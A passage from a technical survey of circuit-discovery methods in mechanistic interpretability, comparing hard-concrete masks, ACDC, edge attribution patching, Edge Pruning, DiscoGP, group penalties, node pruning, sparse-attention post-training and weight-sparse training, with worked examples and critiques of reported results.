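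The gate is open when $\bar s > 0$, which means $s > -\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

$$\log\frac{u}{1-u} > \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha .$$

The left side has a logistic distribution, and a logistic variable exceeds a number $c$ with probability $\sigma(-c)$. Therefore

$$P(z\neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

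The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected L0 penalty, which is a smooth function of the learned parameters. With the usual stretch limits of −0.1 and 1.1, a temperature of 2/3 and $\log\alpha = 0$, the expression in brackets is $\tfrac23\log 11 \approx 1.60$, so the gate is open with probability 0.83. A gate counts as open if its value is above 0. It is exactly 0 with probability 0.17, exactly 1 with probability 0.17, and otherwise in between. If training lowers $\log\alpha$ to −4, the probability that the gate is open falls to 0.08.

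An alternative is a step gate, which is 1 if a learned score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Since a step has zero slope, the straight-through method uses the step on the forward pass but treats the gate as equal to the score on the backward pass. Every circuit it tries therefore keeps or removes each edge entirely. Louizos and colleagues object that the gradients are biased. Suppose the loss depends on one gate as $(z-0.4)^2$. The loss is 0.16 with the gate closed and 0.36 with it open, so the gate should close. But gradient descent lowers the score when $z=1$ and raises it when $z=0$, so the gate keeps flipping.

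### Greedy search and gradient scores

In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush proposed subnetwork probing, an early form of mask learning on a frozen language model. ACDC's developers tested a version of it that gates nodes, along with a method that removes attention heads in order of estimated importance. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that both did worse than ACDC. A later variant, Edge-SP, gates edges and is quick on small problems. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), all 120 of its runs completed 300 updates within a 30-minute limit.

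ACDC's greedy search never restores an edge it has cut, so its result can depend on the order in which it tests the edges. If either of two edges can compensate for the loss of the other, ACDC can cut the one it tests first but must then keep the other.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces ACDC's edge-by-edge tests with a linear estimate. The score of an edge is

$$(\tilde y_j - y_j)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

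where $x_i$ is the input to component $i$ and $L$ is the chosen loss or task score. The first factor is the change in the signal if the edge were cut, and the second is the sensitivity of $L$ to that change. As *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes, two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once. The researcher then keeps as many of the top-scoring edges as the budget allows.

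EAP's estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Say the output is $\sigma(x)$, with $x = 8$ on the original prompt and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. Cutting the edge lowers the output from almost 1 to 0.5, but the slope at $x = 8$ is only 0.0003, so EAP predicts a drop of about 0.003. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input. Five evenly spaced points are enough here to recover the true drop of 0.50. Neither method tests the effect of cutting many edges at once, which finding a small circuit requires.

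### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues returned to learned masks but put the gates on edges. They treated each head's query, key and value as separate inputs, so each edge into a head feeds only one of the three. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges if the embeddings and the output count as one node each.

Gating edges creates a problem of bookkeeping. In an ordinary transformer every component reads the same running sum, the residual stream. Once each pair of components has its own gate, each component needs its own sum. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep every earlier output as a separate entry in a list, which they call a disentangled residual stream, and add up a gated version of the list at each component's input:

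$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big).$$

The list takes more GPU memory than a single sum. The replacement values $\tilde y_j$ come from running the full model on the corrupted prompt.

They don't set a fixed price per edge either. They choose a target $t$ for the share of closed gates and add $\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$ to the loss, where $s$ is the current share. Gradient ascent adjusts the two multipliers, so the pressure grows while the mask lags behind the target. The target rises steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, in some runs to a value above 1. No mask can reach that, but runs tend to settle slightly below the target. Edge gates alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so each node has a gate too, and an edge is open only if both its own gate and the gate of its source node are open. (The paper prints the hard-concrete formula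 with the noise multiplied by 2/3 instead of divided by it. Anyone who copies it literally gets an open probability of 0.97 at $\log\alpha=0$ instead of 0.83.)

Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on held-out prompts, whereas earlier studies had often scored circuits on the same prompts used to find them. Their hardest test in GPT-2 small was the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates. The table compares circuits that keep about 3.4% of the edges (1,100).

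| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

At this size, the ACDC and EAP circuits both do worse than guessing evenly between the two names, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning matches ACDC's best comparable circuit with about 390 edges (1.2% of the total) instead of 1,040 (3.2%). Its running time hardly grows with the number of examples because the number of training steps is fixed. Its 3,000 steps of 32 examples make about one pass through the large set.

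The advantage is also large on a greater-than task, where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. It is small when the Mary-and-John task has a single template and when the model only has to choose between "he" and "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that one-edge-at-a-time and linear methods are good enough on simple tasks, which fits the results, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

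Edge Pruning recovered the exact circuits of two small programs that Tracr compiled into transformers. The penalty strength was hard to tune for the program that reverses lists, and that run needed 6,000 steps. A researcher who doesn't know the true circuit can't tune the penalty against it. On GPT-2 small, runs with 12 random seeds gave circuits with nearly the same sparsity and faithfulness but partly different edges. Pairs of these circuits had an intersection-over-union of 0.5 to 0.7, so two circuits of equal size would share between two thirds and about four fifths of their edges.

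The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a code model with about 3.9 million edges in this kind of graph. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True", given either an instruction or three worked examples. The circuit for instructions had 1,041 edges and answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for worked examples had 1,464 edges and answered 87.25% correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

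The two circuits share 653 edges, whereas random circuits of these sizes would share fewer than one on average. The shared edges alone reach 72.5% accuracy with instructions and 68.25% with examples, which is good evidence that the two ways of prompting use much of the same mechanism. The instruction circuit describes the model less well than its accuracy suggests, because it gives the model's own answer on only 90% of the prompts, so some of its correct answers must be on prompts that the model gets wrong. A thousand edges are also hard to interpret. The paper interprets only one pair of heads, which seems to combine an operator with the values on either side of it, and presents this interpretation as a hypothesis.

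### Recent comparisons

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, they chose the smallest circuit they tried that kept at least 85% of the model's margin between the two names. That circuit had 256 to 268 edges for Edge Pruning, depending on the seed, and 6,498 for EAP-IG, a fifth of the graph. The ACDC circuit had 402 edges, but they didn't select it by the same rule.

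EAP-IG's larger circuit agreed with the model more often. With replacement values from other prompts, it matched the model on 97.8% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, compared with 93.7% for Edge Pruning and 91.5% for ACDC. On the prompts that the model gets wrong (only 884 in 100,000), it matched on 51.4%, compared with 17.6% for Edge Pruning and 24.8% for ACDC. All three methods searched for circuits that match the model's output distribution, including its errors, but the two smaller circuits still leave out most of what produces those errors.

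The results also depend on which values replace those on the cut edges. When the replacements came from corrupted prompts, Edge Pruning's circuits had a normalised margin of 1.00, the same as the full model's. When the replacements were mean values, the margin rose to 1.49.

EAP-IG does much worse than ACDC when their circuits have the same number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reduced EAP-IG's circuits to the number of edges that ACDC had kept, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits reached 2–15% of the full model's accuracy and ACDC's reached 79–99%. EAP-IG needed many more edges for comparable faithfulness. Even so, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

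The two findings are compatible. Gradient scores take little compute to rank edges, and they work if the researcher can keep a large share of the edges. For small circuits, the evidence favours ACDC or a learned mask, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also concludes that optimised masks tend to beat heuristic searches. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then pruning, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* develops a combination of this kind. If attribution comes first, however, the mask cannot recover any edge that EAP wrongly discards.

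These methods are hard to apply to SAE features. Yin and colleagues point out that a mask needs one gate for every candidate edge, and two neighbouring layers can have about a billion candidate edges. Mask learning is also non-convex, so training can produce different masks from different starting points.

### Pruning weights and edges together

An edge mask leaves the inside of each component intact. If a circuit keeps one edge out of an MLP, it keeps all of that MLP's weights. DiscoGP, the method that *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* introduced, learns one mask over edges and another over individual weights. The gates are step gates with straight-through gradients, and random noise in the scores lets training try both settings. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), which applies DiscoGP to models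 of sound, gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

The fidelity term favors circuits that reproduce the model's outputs, and the sparsity term penalizes open gates. The completeness term favors circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model performing badly. Unlike Edge Pruning, this method builds a form of the necessity test into the search, so a good score on that test with similar prompts is no longer independent confirmation.

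*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* reports three joint-pruning results, in which DiscoGP kept 1.8–3.3% of the weights and 2–3% of the edges, with a KL divergence between 0.003 and 0.057.

A neuron stays active until it has lost every input, so removing 97% of the weights can leave almost every neuron active. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights. If the surviving 3% of weights were scattered at random, the chance that a given neuron lost all its inputs would be $0.97^{768}$, or about 7 in 100 billion.

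### Penalties on groups

The group lasso addresses this by penalising related entries together. Divide the entries $w$ into groups, for example all the edges into one head, and charge

$$\lambda\sum_g \sqrt{|g|}\;\|w_g\|_2 ,$$

where $|g|$ is the number of entries in the group and $\|w_g\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This norm has a sharp corner where all the entries are zero together, so the penalty removes groups whole. If $a_g$ is the set of values that fits the data best, and moving away from it costs $\tfrac12\|w_g-a_g\|_2^2$, the solution is

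$$w_g = a_g\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda\sqrt{|g|}}{\|a_g\|_2}\right).$$

Every entry in a surviving group shrinks by the same proportion. The sparse group lasso adds an L1 penalty, which can also delete single entries inside a surviving group. To solve it, apply the L1 shrinkage to each entry first and the group shrinkage to what remains. Take two heads with two edges each:

| Penalty | Head 1, best values (3, 0.3) | Head 2, best values (0.6, 0.2) |
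|---|---|---|
| L1 with λ = 0.5 | (2.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Group with λ = 0.5 | (2.30, 0.23) | (0, 0) |
| L1 with λ = 0.4 plus group with λ = 0.2 | (2.32, 0) | (0, 0) |

The L1 penalty alone leaves a weak edge in head 2, so a reader would have to account for a second head. The group penalty alone removes head 2 but keeps the weak edge in head 1. Using both penalties gives the simplest graph, with one head and one edge.

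A tree-structured penalty extends this to nested groups, with edges inside heads and heads inside layers. It penalizes the norm at every level, and thresholds are applied to edges first, then heads, then layers. Suppose the layer also has a threshold of 0.3. A layer that contains both heads from the last row still has a norm of 2.32, which the threshold reduces to 2.02, so the layer stays. If the remaining norm of its heads had been only 0.1, the whole layer would have been removed.

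Group penalties rely on the parts of a behaviour lying together in the architecture's own units, and they do badly when the parts are spread out differently. For example, an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If one neuron has a value of 3 and the others are at zero, L1 with $\lambda=0.5$ shrinks that value to 2.5. The group penalty deletes the whole MLP, including the important neuron, because the group's norm is only 3 and the threshold is $0.5\sqrt{3072} \approx 28$.

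In a frozen network, such penalties would have to act on gates, since shrinking the weights would change the model. Hard-concrete gates are a simpler method. Louizos and colleagues give all the members of a group one shared gate, and the penalty is the group's size times the probability that the gate is open. Edge Pruning multiplies a node gate by an edge gate, which has a similar effect to a tree penalty because closing the node gate closes every edge that leaves the node. Once rounded to 0 or 1, gates also avoid shrinking the components that are kept.

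### From coarse units to fine ones

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gates only nodes, but it gates whole attention and MLP blocks, heads, and single neurons in the same run. A hard-concrete gate on each node blends the node's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts. The loss combines a KL term, an expected L0 penalty, and a term that rewards a margin between the right and wrong answers. After training, a gate stays open if its open probability is above one half, and closing a block also closes everything inside it. Gao and colleagues also gate nodes when they search for circuits in weight-sparse models.

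The number of gates grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of node pairs, so the search needs between an eleventh and a third of the GPU memory of earlier methods. It ran on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU. The results for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 were as follows:

| Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | First-layer MLP neurons removed | KL divergence | Margin | Accuracy |
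|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | −0.18 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 6.687 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
| Node pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 5.01 | 95.8% |

Node pruning clearly finds circuits with fewer nodes at about the same accuracy. Counting nodes gives it an advantage, though, because an edge method can cut most of a head's connections without removing the head. Edge Pruning has the lowest KL divergence here, as it does on the pronoun and greater-than tasks. Its margin of 3.62 is also close to the full model's, which was 3.56 on the sentences of Wang and colleagues, while the other two masks give the right name a larger margin. A likely reason for node pruning's larger margin is that its loss includes a term that rewards a margin. A node mask doesn't show which connections between the surviving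 nodes matter.

DiscoGP's divergence of 6.687 is over a hundred times the largest value reported in the DiscoGP paper. The two studies may use different replacement values and settings, so one of the results could come from conditions DiscoGP wasn't trained for. I would not rank DiscoGP on either number until every method is tested with the same replacement values.

Haider and colleagues also conclude that different tasks have differently shaped circuits, with most MLP blocks essential for Mary-and-John and most removable for greater-than. Their table shows a difference between the tasks in neurons but not in blocks. Node pruning removed half of the MLP blocks for both tasks, but it removed 90.9% of first-layer MLP neurons for greater-than and 73.6% for Mary-and-John.

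*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) searches a coarse version of the graph before the fine one. The method first trains transcoders and joins their features into a graph. Each edge weight is the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, multiplied by the earlier feature's activation. Spectral clustering then repeatedly merges strongly connected features into larger nodes, which gives a series of coarser graphs. A second neural network predicts which large nodes belong to the circuit. The search expands only those nodes, works down to single features, and finishes with ablation tests.

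The reported circuits come from models of up to 70 billion parameters. For addition modulo 113, they range from 49 nodes in GPT-2 small, which keep 97% of the full model's accuracy, to 347 nodes in Llama-70B, which keep 82%. Testing a large node before its contents is sensible, because the search can skip the contents of any node it rejects, but the evidence for this approach is poor.

The preservation score is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, but Uddin and colleagues don't report the full models' accuracies. This matters most on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers. If the full model gets 60% right, random guessing would give a preservation score of 83%, and the reported scores are 81–86%. The graph also leaves out attention, which the researchers call critical for such tasks, and the transcoders leave 15–20% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

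Some of the comparisons are hard to believe. The paper lists an exhaustive search in GPT-2 small that found a 47-node circuit in four hours. Those 47 nodes alone have $2^{47}$ subsets, and testing them all in that time would mean testing about ten billion circuits per second. The paper also says that ACDC runs out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters, yet *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports ACDC circuits for a model of that size. It says that existing methods fail beyond two billion parameters, although Edge Pruning had worked on a 13-billion-parameter model two years earlier.

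Its figures for its own method also conflict. One table lists 28,400 seconds (just under eight hours) for the run on Llama-70B, while another lists 28.4 hours for models of that size. In a third table, the version without a hierarchy takes 0.3 times as long as the full method, although the text attributes the savings in computation to the hierarchy. (That column may be mislabeled and show speeds instead.) The claimed reduction from $2^n$ steps to $n^2\log n$ comes from skipping most subsets, and the proof doesn't show that the search finds the smallest faithful circuit, or any faithful one.

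Uddin and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses, including the omission of attention and the risk of circularity in using ablation both to select a circuit and to validate it. They share their code only on request. Their method is best treated as a proposal until someone reproduces the Llama results and reports the full models' accuracy alongside them.

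## Can the attention of a trained model be made sparse without losing performance?

A mask removes edges without changing the network's weights, so if the network spreads a behaviour over sixty heads, even the best mask can't simplify it much. Another option is to keep training the network with a penalty on its connections, in the hope that it learns to do the same things with fewer of them. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) try this in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* on attention graphs, whose edges run between token positions.

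Two small transformers trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers illustrate the idea. Both get the sums right. The ordinary one spreads information about each digit over all the token positions, and its attention patterns are hard to read. The other was trained with a penalty on attention edges. Its first layer attends to the digits that need adding, and its second attends to the carry only when there is one.

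### Why an L1 penalty does nothing here

Attention weights are positive and sum to one in each row, so the L1 sum for a head on a 64-token input is always 64, whatever the head attends to. An L1 penalty on these weights therefore has zero gradient.

A penalty on the entropy of each row favours concentrated attention, but the softmax never gives an exact zero, and a small weight can still carry a lot of information. Each edge carries the attention weight times the value vector. A weight of 0.01 on a value vector of length 100 contributes a vector of the same length as a weight of 0.5 on a value vector of length 2, so training can shrink the weight and enlarge the value vector to compensate.

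Deleting small attention weights after training has the same problem. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) points out that ordinary training doesn't force the position that matters to get the highest weight, so a threshold may keep useless edges and cut a necessary one.

Some replacements for the softmax, such as sparsemax, set some attention weights to exactly zero. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) tried several on classification problems where one part of the input determines the label. Sparsemax improved the rate at which attention picked out that part by more than 10%, while entropy penalties gave no improvement. But *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) found that sparse attention didn't point to a small set of influential words in three text classification tasks. Attention acts on internal vectors, and these were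 only weakly related to the words at the same positions. This matters less for circuits, whose nodes are internal, but an edge from the position of "Mary" in a late layer may carry something other than the name.

### A gate for every pair of tokens

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner put a random gate on each pair of positions. They were building a world model, a network that predicts how the objects in a scene will move, and their tokens were objects. Draye and colleagues use the same gates in language models. With $q_i$ the query at position $i$ and $k_j$ the key at position $j$,

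$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \left[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The penalty is the expected number of open gates,

$$\mathbb{E}|A| = \sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i^\top k_j),$$

which is an L0 penalty on attention edges. Training gets gradients through these random gates with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds noise and smooths much as the hard-concrete gate does, but the forward pass uses exact zeros and ones.

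The gates need no new parameters, so a pretrained model's weights can be loaded directly. The random gates damage the model at first, but Draye and colleagues found that it recovered within a small number of training steps.

The gate and the softmax use the same score but respond to it differently. A score of −6.1 opens a gate only 0.22% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the softmax divides scores by 8, so a key with that score still gets 47% of the attention weight of a key with a score of 0. The softmax also depends only on the differences between a query's scores, so lowering them all by 10 leaves the softmax unchanged but closes nearly every gate.

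The weights that survive aren't rescaled to sum to one, so a head can move no information, which an ordinary head can do only if the values are zero. This is probably why the retrained model relies less on attention sinks. Heads in the later layers of GPT-2 direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In the retrained model, this attention drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward (counting from 0).

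Top-k attention, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring positions for each query, also gives exact zeros. Draye and colleagues rejected it because it doesn't let the number of edges vary between heads and contexts.

Edges in successive layers also combine into longer paths. If token 1 feeds token 2 in the first layer and token 2 feeds token 3 in the second, token 3 depends on token 1, although neither layer has an edge between them. Lei and colleagues count such paths with the product

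$$\bar A = (A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I),$$

where $A^l$ holds the gates of layer $l$ and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream. They penalise the number of paths. Draye and colleagues penalise only the number of edges in each layer, so a sparse pattern in every layer could still leave many long routes between tokens.

The world models can be tested against known graphs. In a version of the game Pong, the learned graph had an average structural Hamming distance of 1.51 from the true one, compared with 6.37 for an ordinary transformer with thresholded attention. In a physics simulation, the distances were 1.17 and 6.29. The comparison favored the ordinary transformer, because Lei and colleagues picked its threshold using the true graph. The sparse model's prediction error was also slightly lower in both cases. However, the true graphs only record which objects affect each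 other in the simulation, so a network could learn the graph and still compute the effects in a way that is hard to follow.

### Holding the loss at a target

With a fixed penalty, the result is sensitive to its strength, and Lei and colleagues found that a strong one can remove every connection. Both groups therefore use GECO, a method that Rezende and Viola developed in 2018 for another kind of network, the variational autoencoder. It fixes the acceptable loss and looks for the fewest edges that achieve it:

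$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau .$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the target. In practice, training alternates between gradient steps on the weights $\theta$ and on a multiplier $\lambda$ in

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)\Big].$$

Suppose closing a gate removes one edge and raises the loss by $\delta$. The objective changes by $\lambda\delta - 1$, so the edge is worth keeping only if $\delta$ is above $1/\lambda$. $\lambda$ rises when the loss is above the target, which makes more edges worth keeping, and falls when the loss is below it, so that training cuts more of them. Edge Pruning instead fixes the share of edges to remove and lets faithfulness vary.

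Draye and colleagues also added a distillation loss to keep the model's predictions close to the original's. They retrained all the weights of GPT-2 small for 1.2 million steps on 64-token sequences. For OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they trained low-rank weight updates for 400,000 steps on 512-token sequences. The runs took 7 and 14 days, respectively, on a single H100 GPU.

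### How many edges are left?

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before retraining | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after retraining | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Edges per head, as a share of causal pairs | 4.6 | 578 |
| Edges per head, as a share of all pairs | 9.0 | 1,153 |

The last two rows convert the percentages into edges for an input of the training length, 64 tokens. Draye and colleagues don't say whether the percentages are of all 4,096 entries in the attention matrix or only of the $64 \times 65/2 = 2{,}080$ that are possible when a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The smaller total seems more natural, since the other entries are zero in the original model too. With either total, the average GPT-2 head keeps fewer than ten edges. A head that attended to the previous token at every position would need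 63, so most heads must be doing very little on most inputs.

The percentages are misleading when models are compared at different sequence lengths. OLMo's share of edges kept is only twice GPT-2's, but each of its heads keeps about 16 times as many edges per token. One edge per token is 3.1% of the causal pairs at GPT-2's 64 tokens and 0.39% at OLMo's 512, so OLMo's heads keep roughly one edge per token on average.

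Making attention sparse nearly preserves performance. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises by about 2% in GPT-2 and 5% in OLMo. The true increase due to sparsity may be larger, because the sparse models were compared with the original models and not with dense models given the same extra training. More training on 64-token sequences might have lowered the dense GPT-2's loss too, and measuring by how much would require a dense control.

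The sparse OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stay close to the original's. These checks don't cover long inputs, and 512 tokens is a quarter of OLMo's context window. Draye and colleagues therefore also tested Llama 3.2 1B with 8,192-token inputs, this time giving a dense and a sparse version the same training. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its attention edges. It scored 91.9% on finding a sentence hidden in a long text, compared with 91.8% for the dense version, and 92.2% on retrieving a passkey, compared with 92.5%.

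They call this preliminary, and it is an easy test for sparse attention because both tasks require the model to find one item and copy it, and at that length keeping 0.4% of the causal pairs still leaves each token about 16 edges per head. Tasks that combine information from many places would be harder, and the paper leaves them to future work. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025), which tests sparse attention as a way to save computation on inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, keeps as little as 5% of the attention, using methods that don't retrain the model.

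### Are the circuits smaller?

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues replaced each component's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt and ranked the components by how much this changed the logit difference. They then kept the highest-ranked components, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

In the copy task, the model receives a string of letters twice and has to predict the last letter of the second copy. The original GPT-2 needs 61 attention heads to do this, while the retrained one needs 9. Those nine look like textbook induction heads, each attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance. The other tasks include Mary-and-John and greater-than for GPT-2 and a longer Mary-and-John task for OLMo. On these other tasks, the retrained models need 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer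 attention edges.

The reduction in heads is better evidence than the reduction in edges, because the method doesn't penalize heads directly and so doesn't guarantee that their number will drop. The penalty acts directly on attention edges, so a model that has lost more than 99% of them will almost inevitably have circuits with fewer edges. Retraining leaves GPT-2 with about 450 times fewer attention edges and OLMo with about 230 times fewer, but the circuits shrink by less than this. A circuit search would therefore probably have ignored many of the removed edges anyway.

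The count of heads depends on the search method. Ranking components one at a time works badly when several of them can do the same job, which is common in dense models. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the choice between EAP-IG and Edge Pruning alone changed the size of the Mary-and-John circuit about 25-fold. A learned mask might find a circuit much smaller than 61 heads for the copy task. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from retraining making circuits easier to find with a simple ranking. That is useful, but it doesn't mean the smallest circuit has become smaller.

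### Which heads connect two features?

Sparse attention also helps with a problem in graphs built from cross-layer transcoders, where a single edge may combine the effects of dozens of attention heads. The nodes in these graphs are features at particular token positions, and a feature can influence a feature at another position only through attention heads.

Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. With $f$ the direction in which one feature writes, $g$ the direction that another reads, and $J$ the linear map between them when the nonlinear parts are frozen, the strength of the edge and the share due to head $h$ are

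$$a = f^\top J g, \qquad a(h) = f^\top J g - f^\top J_{-h}\, g ,$$

where $J_{-h}$ leaves out every path through $h$. On ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge's strength took an average of 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions within heads. Closed gates contribute exactly zero and can be skipped, which cut the computation from several hours per graph to several minutes.

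One example uses the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of the influence that features for "large" have on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. All five connect the position of "large" to the last position. Features for "large" and "opposite" shape their keys, and features that respond to text in quotation marks shape their queries. Draye and colleagues conclude that the heads fetch "large" and help turn it into "small". This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single prompt and relies on linear estimates through an approximate replacement for the MLPs. Ablating the five heads in the retrained model would test the conclusion more directly.

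### Is it still the same network?

Draye and colleagues say they don't aim to preserve the original model's circuits, and their comparison suggests that the circuits changed a lot. On the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 overlap by 40–50%. For single attention edges on general text, the overlap is 5–10%, compared with 2–5% when they matched heads at random.

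The 40–50% overlap in heads also needs to be compared with chance. Two random sets of $k$ heads out of 144 share $k/144$ of their members on average, which is 14% for sets of 20 and 42% for sets of 60. The observed overlap could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the size of the sets.

The distillation loss compares only outputs, so it can't show whether the sparse model computes them the same way as the original GPT-2. The nine copying heads are therefore candidates to test by ablation in the original model. This matters much less to someone who can deploy the sparse model instead, because the circuit then describes the network in use.

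No independent group seems to have published a replication. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers attention-sparse training, but Draye co-wrote it. A good first step for a replication would be to test a dense model after the same retraining. The circuit comparisons use the original GPT-2 and OLMo, so some of the change may come from training on short sequences rather than from sparsity.

### Making the values readable instead

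Even a perfectly sparse attention graph shows only where information moves. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) leaves the attention pattern dense and constrains the values that heads pass along it. Each number in a head's value vector passes through a sigmoid, $v = \sigma(W_v x)$, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can act as a detector for one feature. Extra penalties encourage the detectors to fire rarely and decisively. The output matrix is left unconstrained. When Oskin instead forced heads to write in terms of vocabulary tokens, their values collapsed to constants that did not depend on the input.

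In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44–62% of the value channels became selective detectors, with the highest shares in the deepest layers. Benchmark scores were close to those of an ordinary model, although one design did worse on a perplexity test. Each result comes from a single training run, and some mixtures of constrained and ordinary heads made training diverge. Oskin trained these models from scratch, so the results aren't evidence about existing networks either. But the two approaches change different parts of a head, so a model could in principle have both gated edges and readable values.

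## What changes when a network is trained with very few weights?

Sparse attention limits which token positions exchange information, but the weight matrices inside each head and MLP stay dense. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI make the weights themselves sparse. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream), the network is less able to spread a concept across many channels. The weight graph might then be sparse enough to read directly.

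### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers in the style of GPT-2, mostly with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They learn to predict Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote. After every step of the optimiser, AdamW, the training code keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero:

$$W_{t+1} = \mathrm{Top}_{k_t}\big(W_t + \Delta W_t\big).$$

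The number of weights kept, $k_t$, is the same fraction of every matrix. This fraction starts at 1 and falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the extreme case, about one weight in 1,000 is left. Biases and token embeddings follow the same rule. This is an L0 constraint that fixes the number of nonzero weights at each step, so it doesn't shrink the remaining weights as an L1 penalty would.

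The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again. But it starts each step from zero, so it must outgrow the smallest remaining weight in a single update. If updates are around 0.01, a zeroed weight can't replace a weight of 0.3 until that weight has shrunk to about 0.01. This may be part of why Gao and colleagues think their method explores the possible sparsity patterns inefficiently. They also get many dead neurons, even though the code tries to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights. When they instead tried the hard-concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues on a small language task, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

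The models also have mild activation sparsity. Only the largest quarter of the values pass through at each point where a component reads, computes or writes. Some activation sparsity helps produce smaller circuits at a given loss, but too much worsens the trade-off between circuit size and loss. The models deliberately keep a dense table of how likely each token is to follow the previous one. This table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store those frequencies.

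### Pruning down to a circuit

A node here is a neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a component's read from or write to one residual channel. These nodes are much smaller than those in Edge Pruning, which are heads and whole MLPs. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

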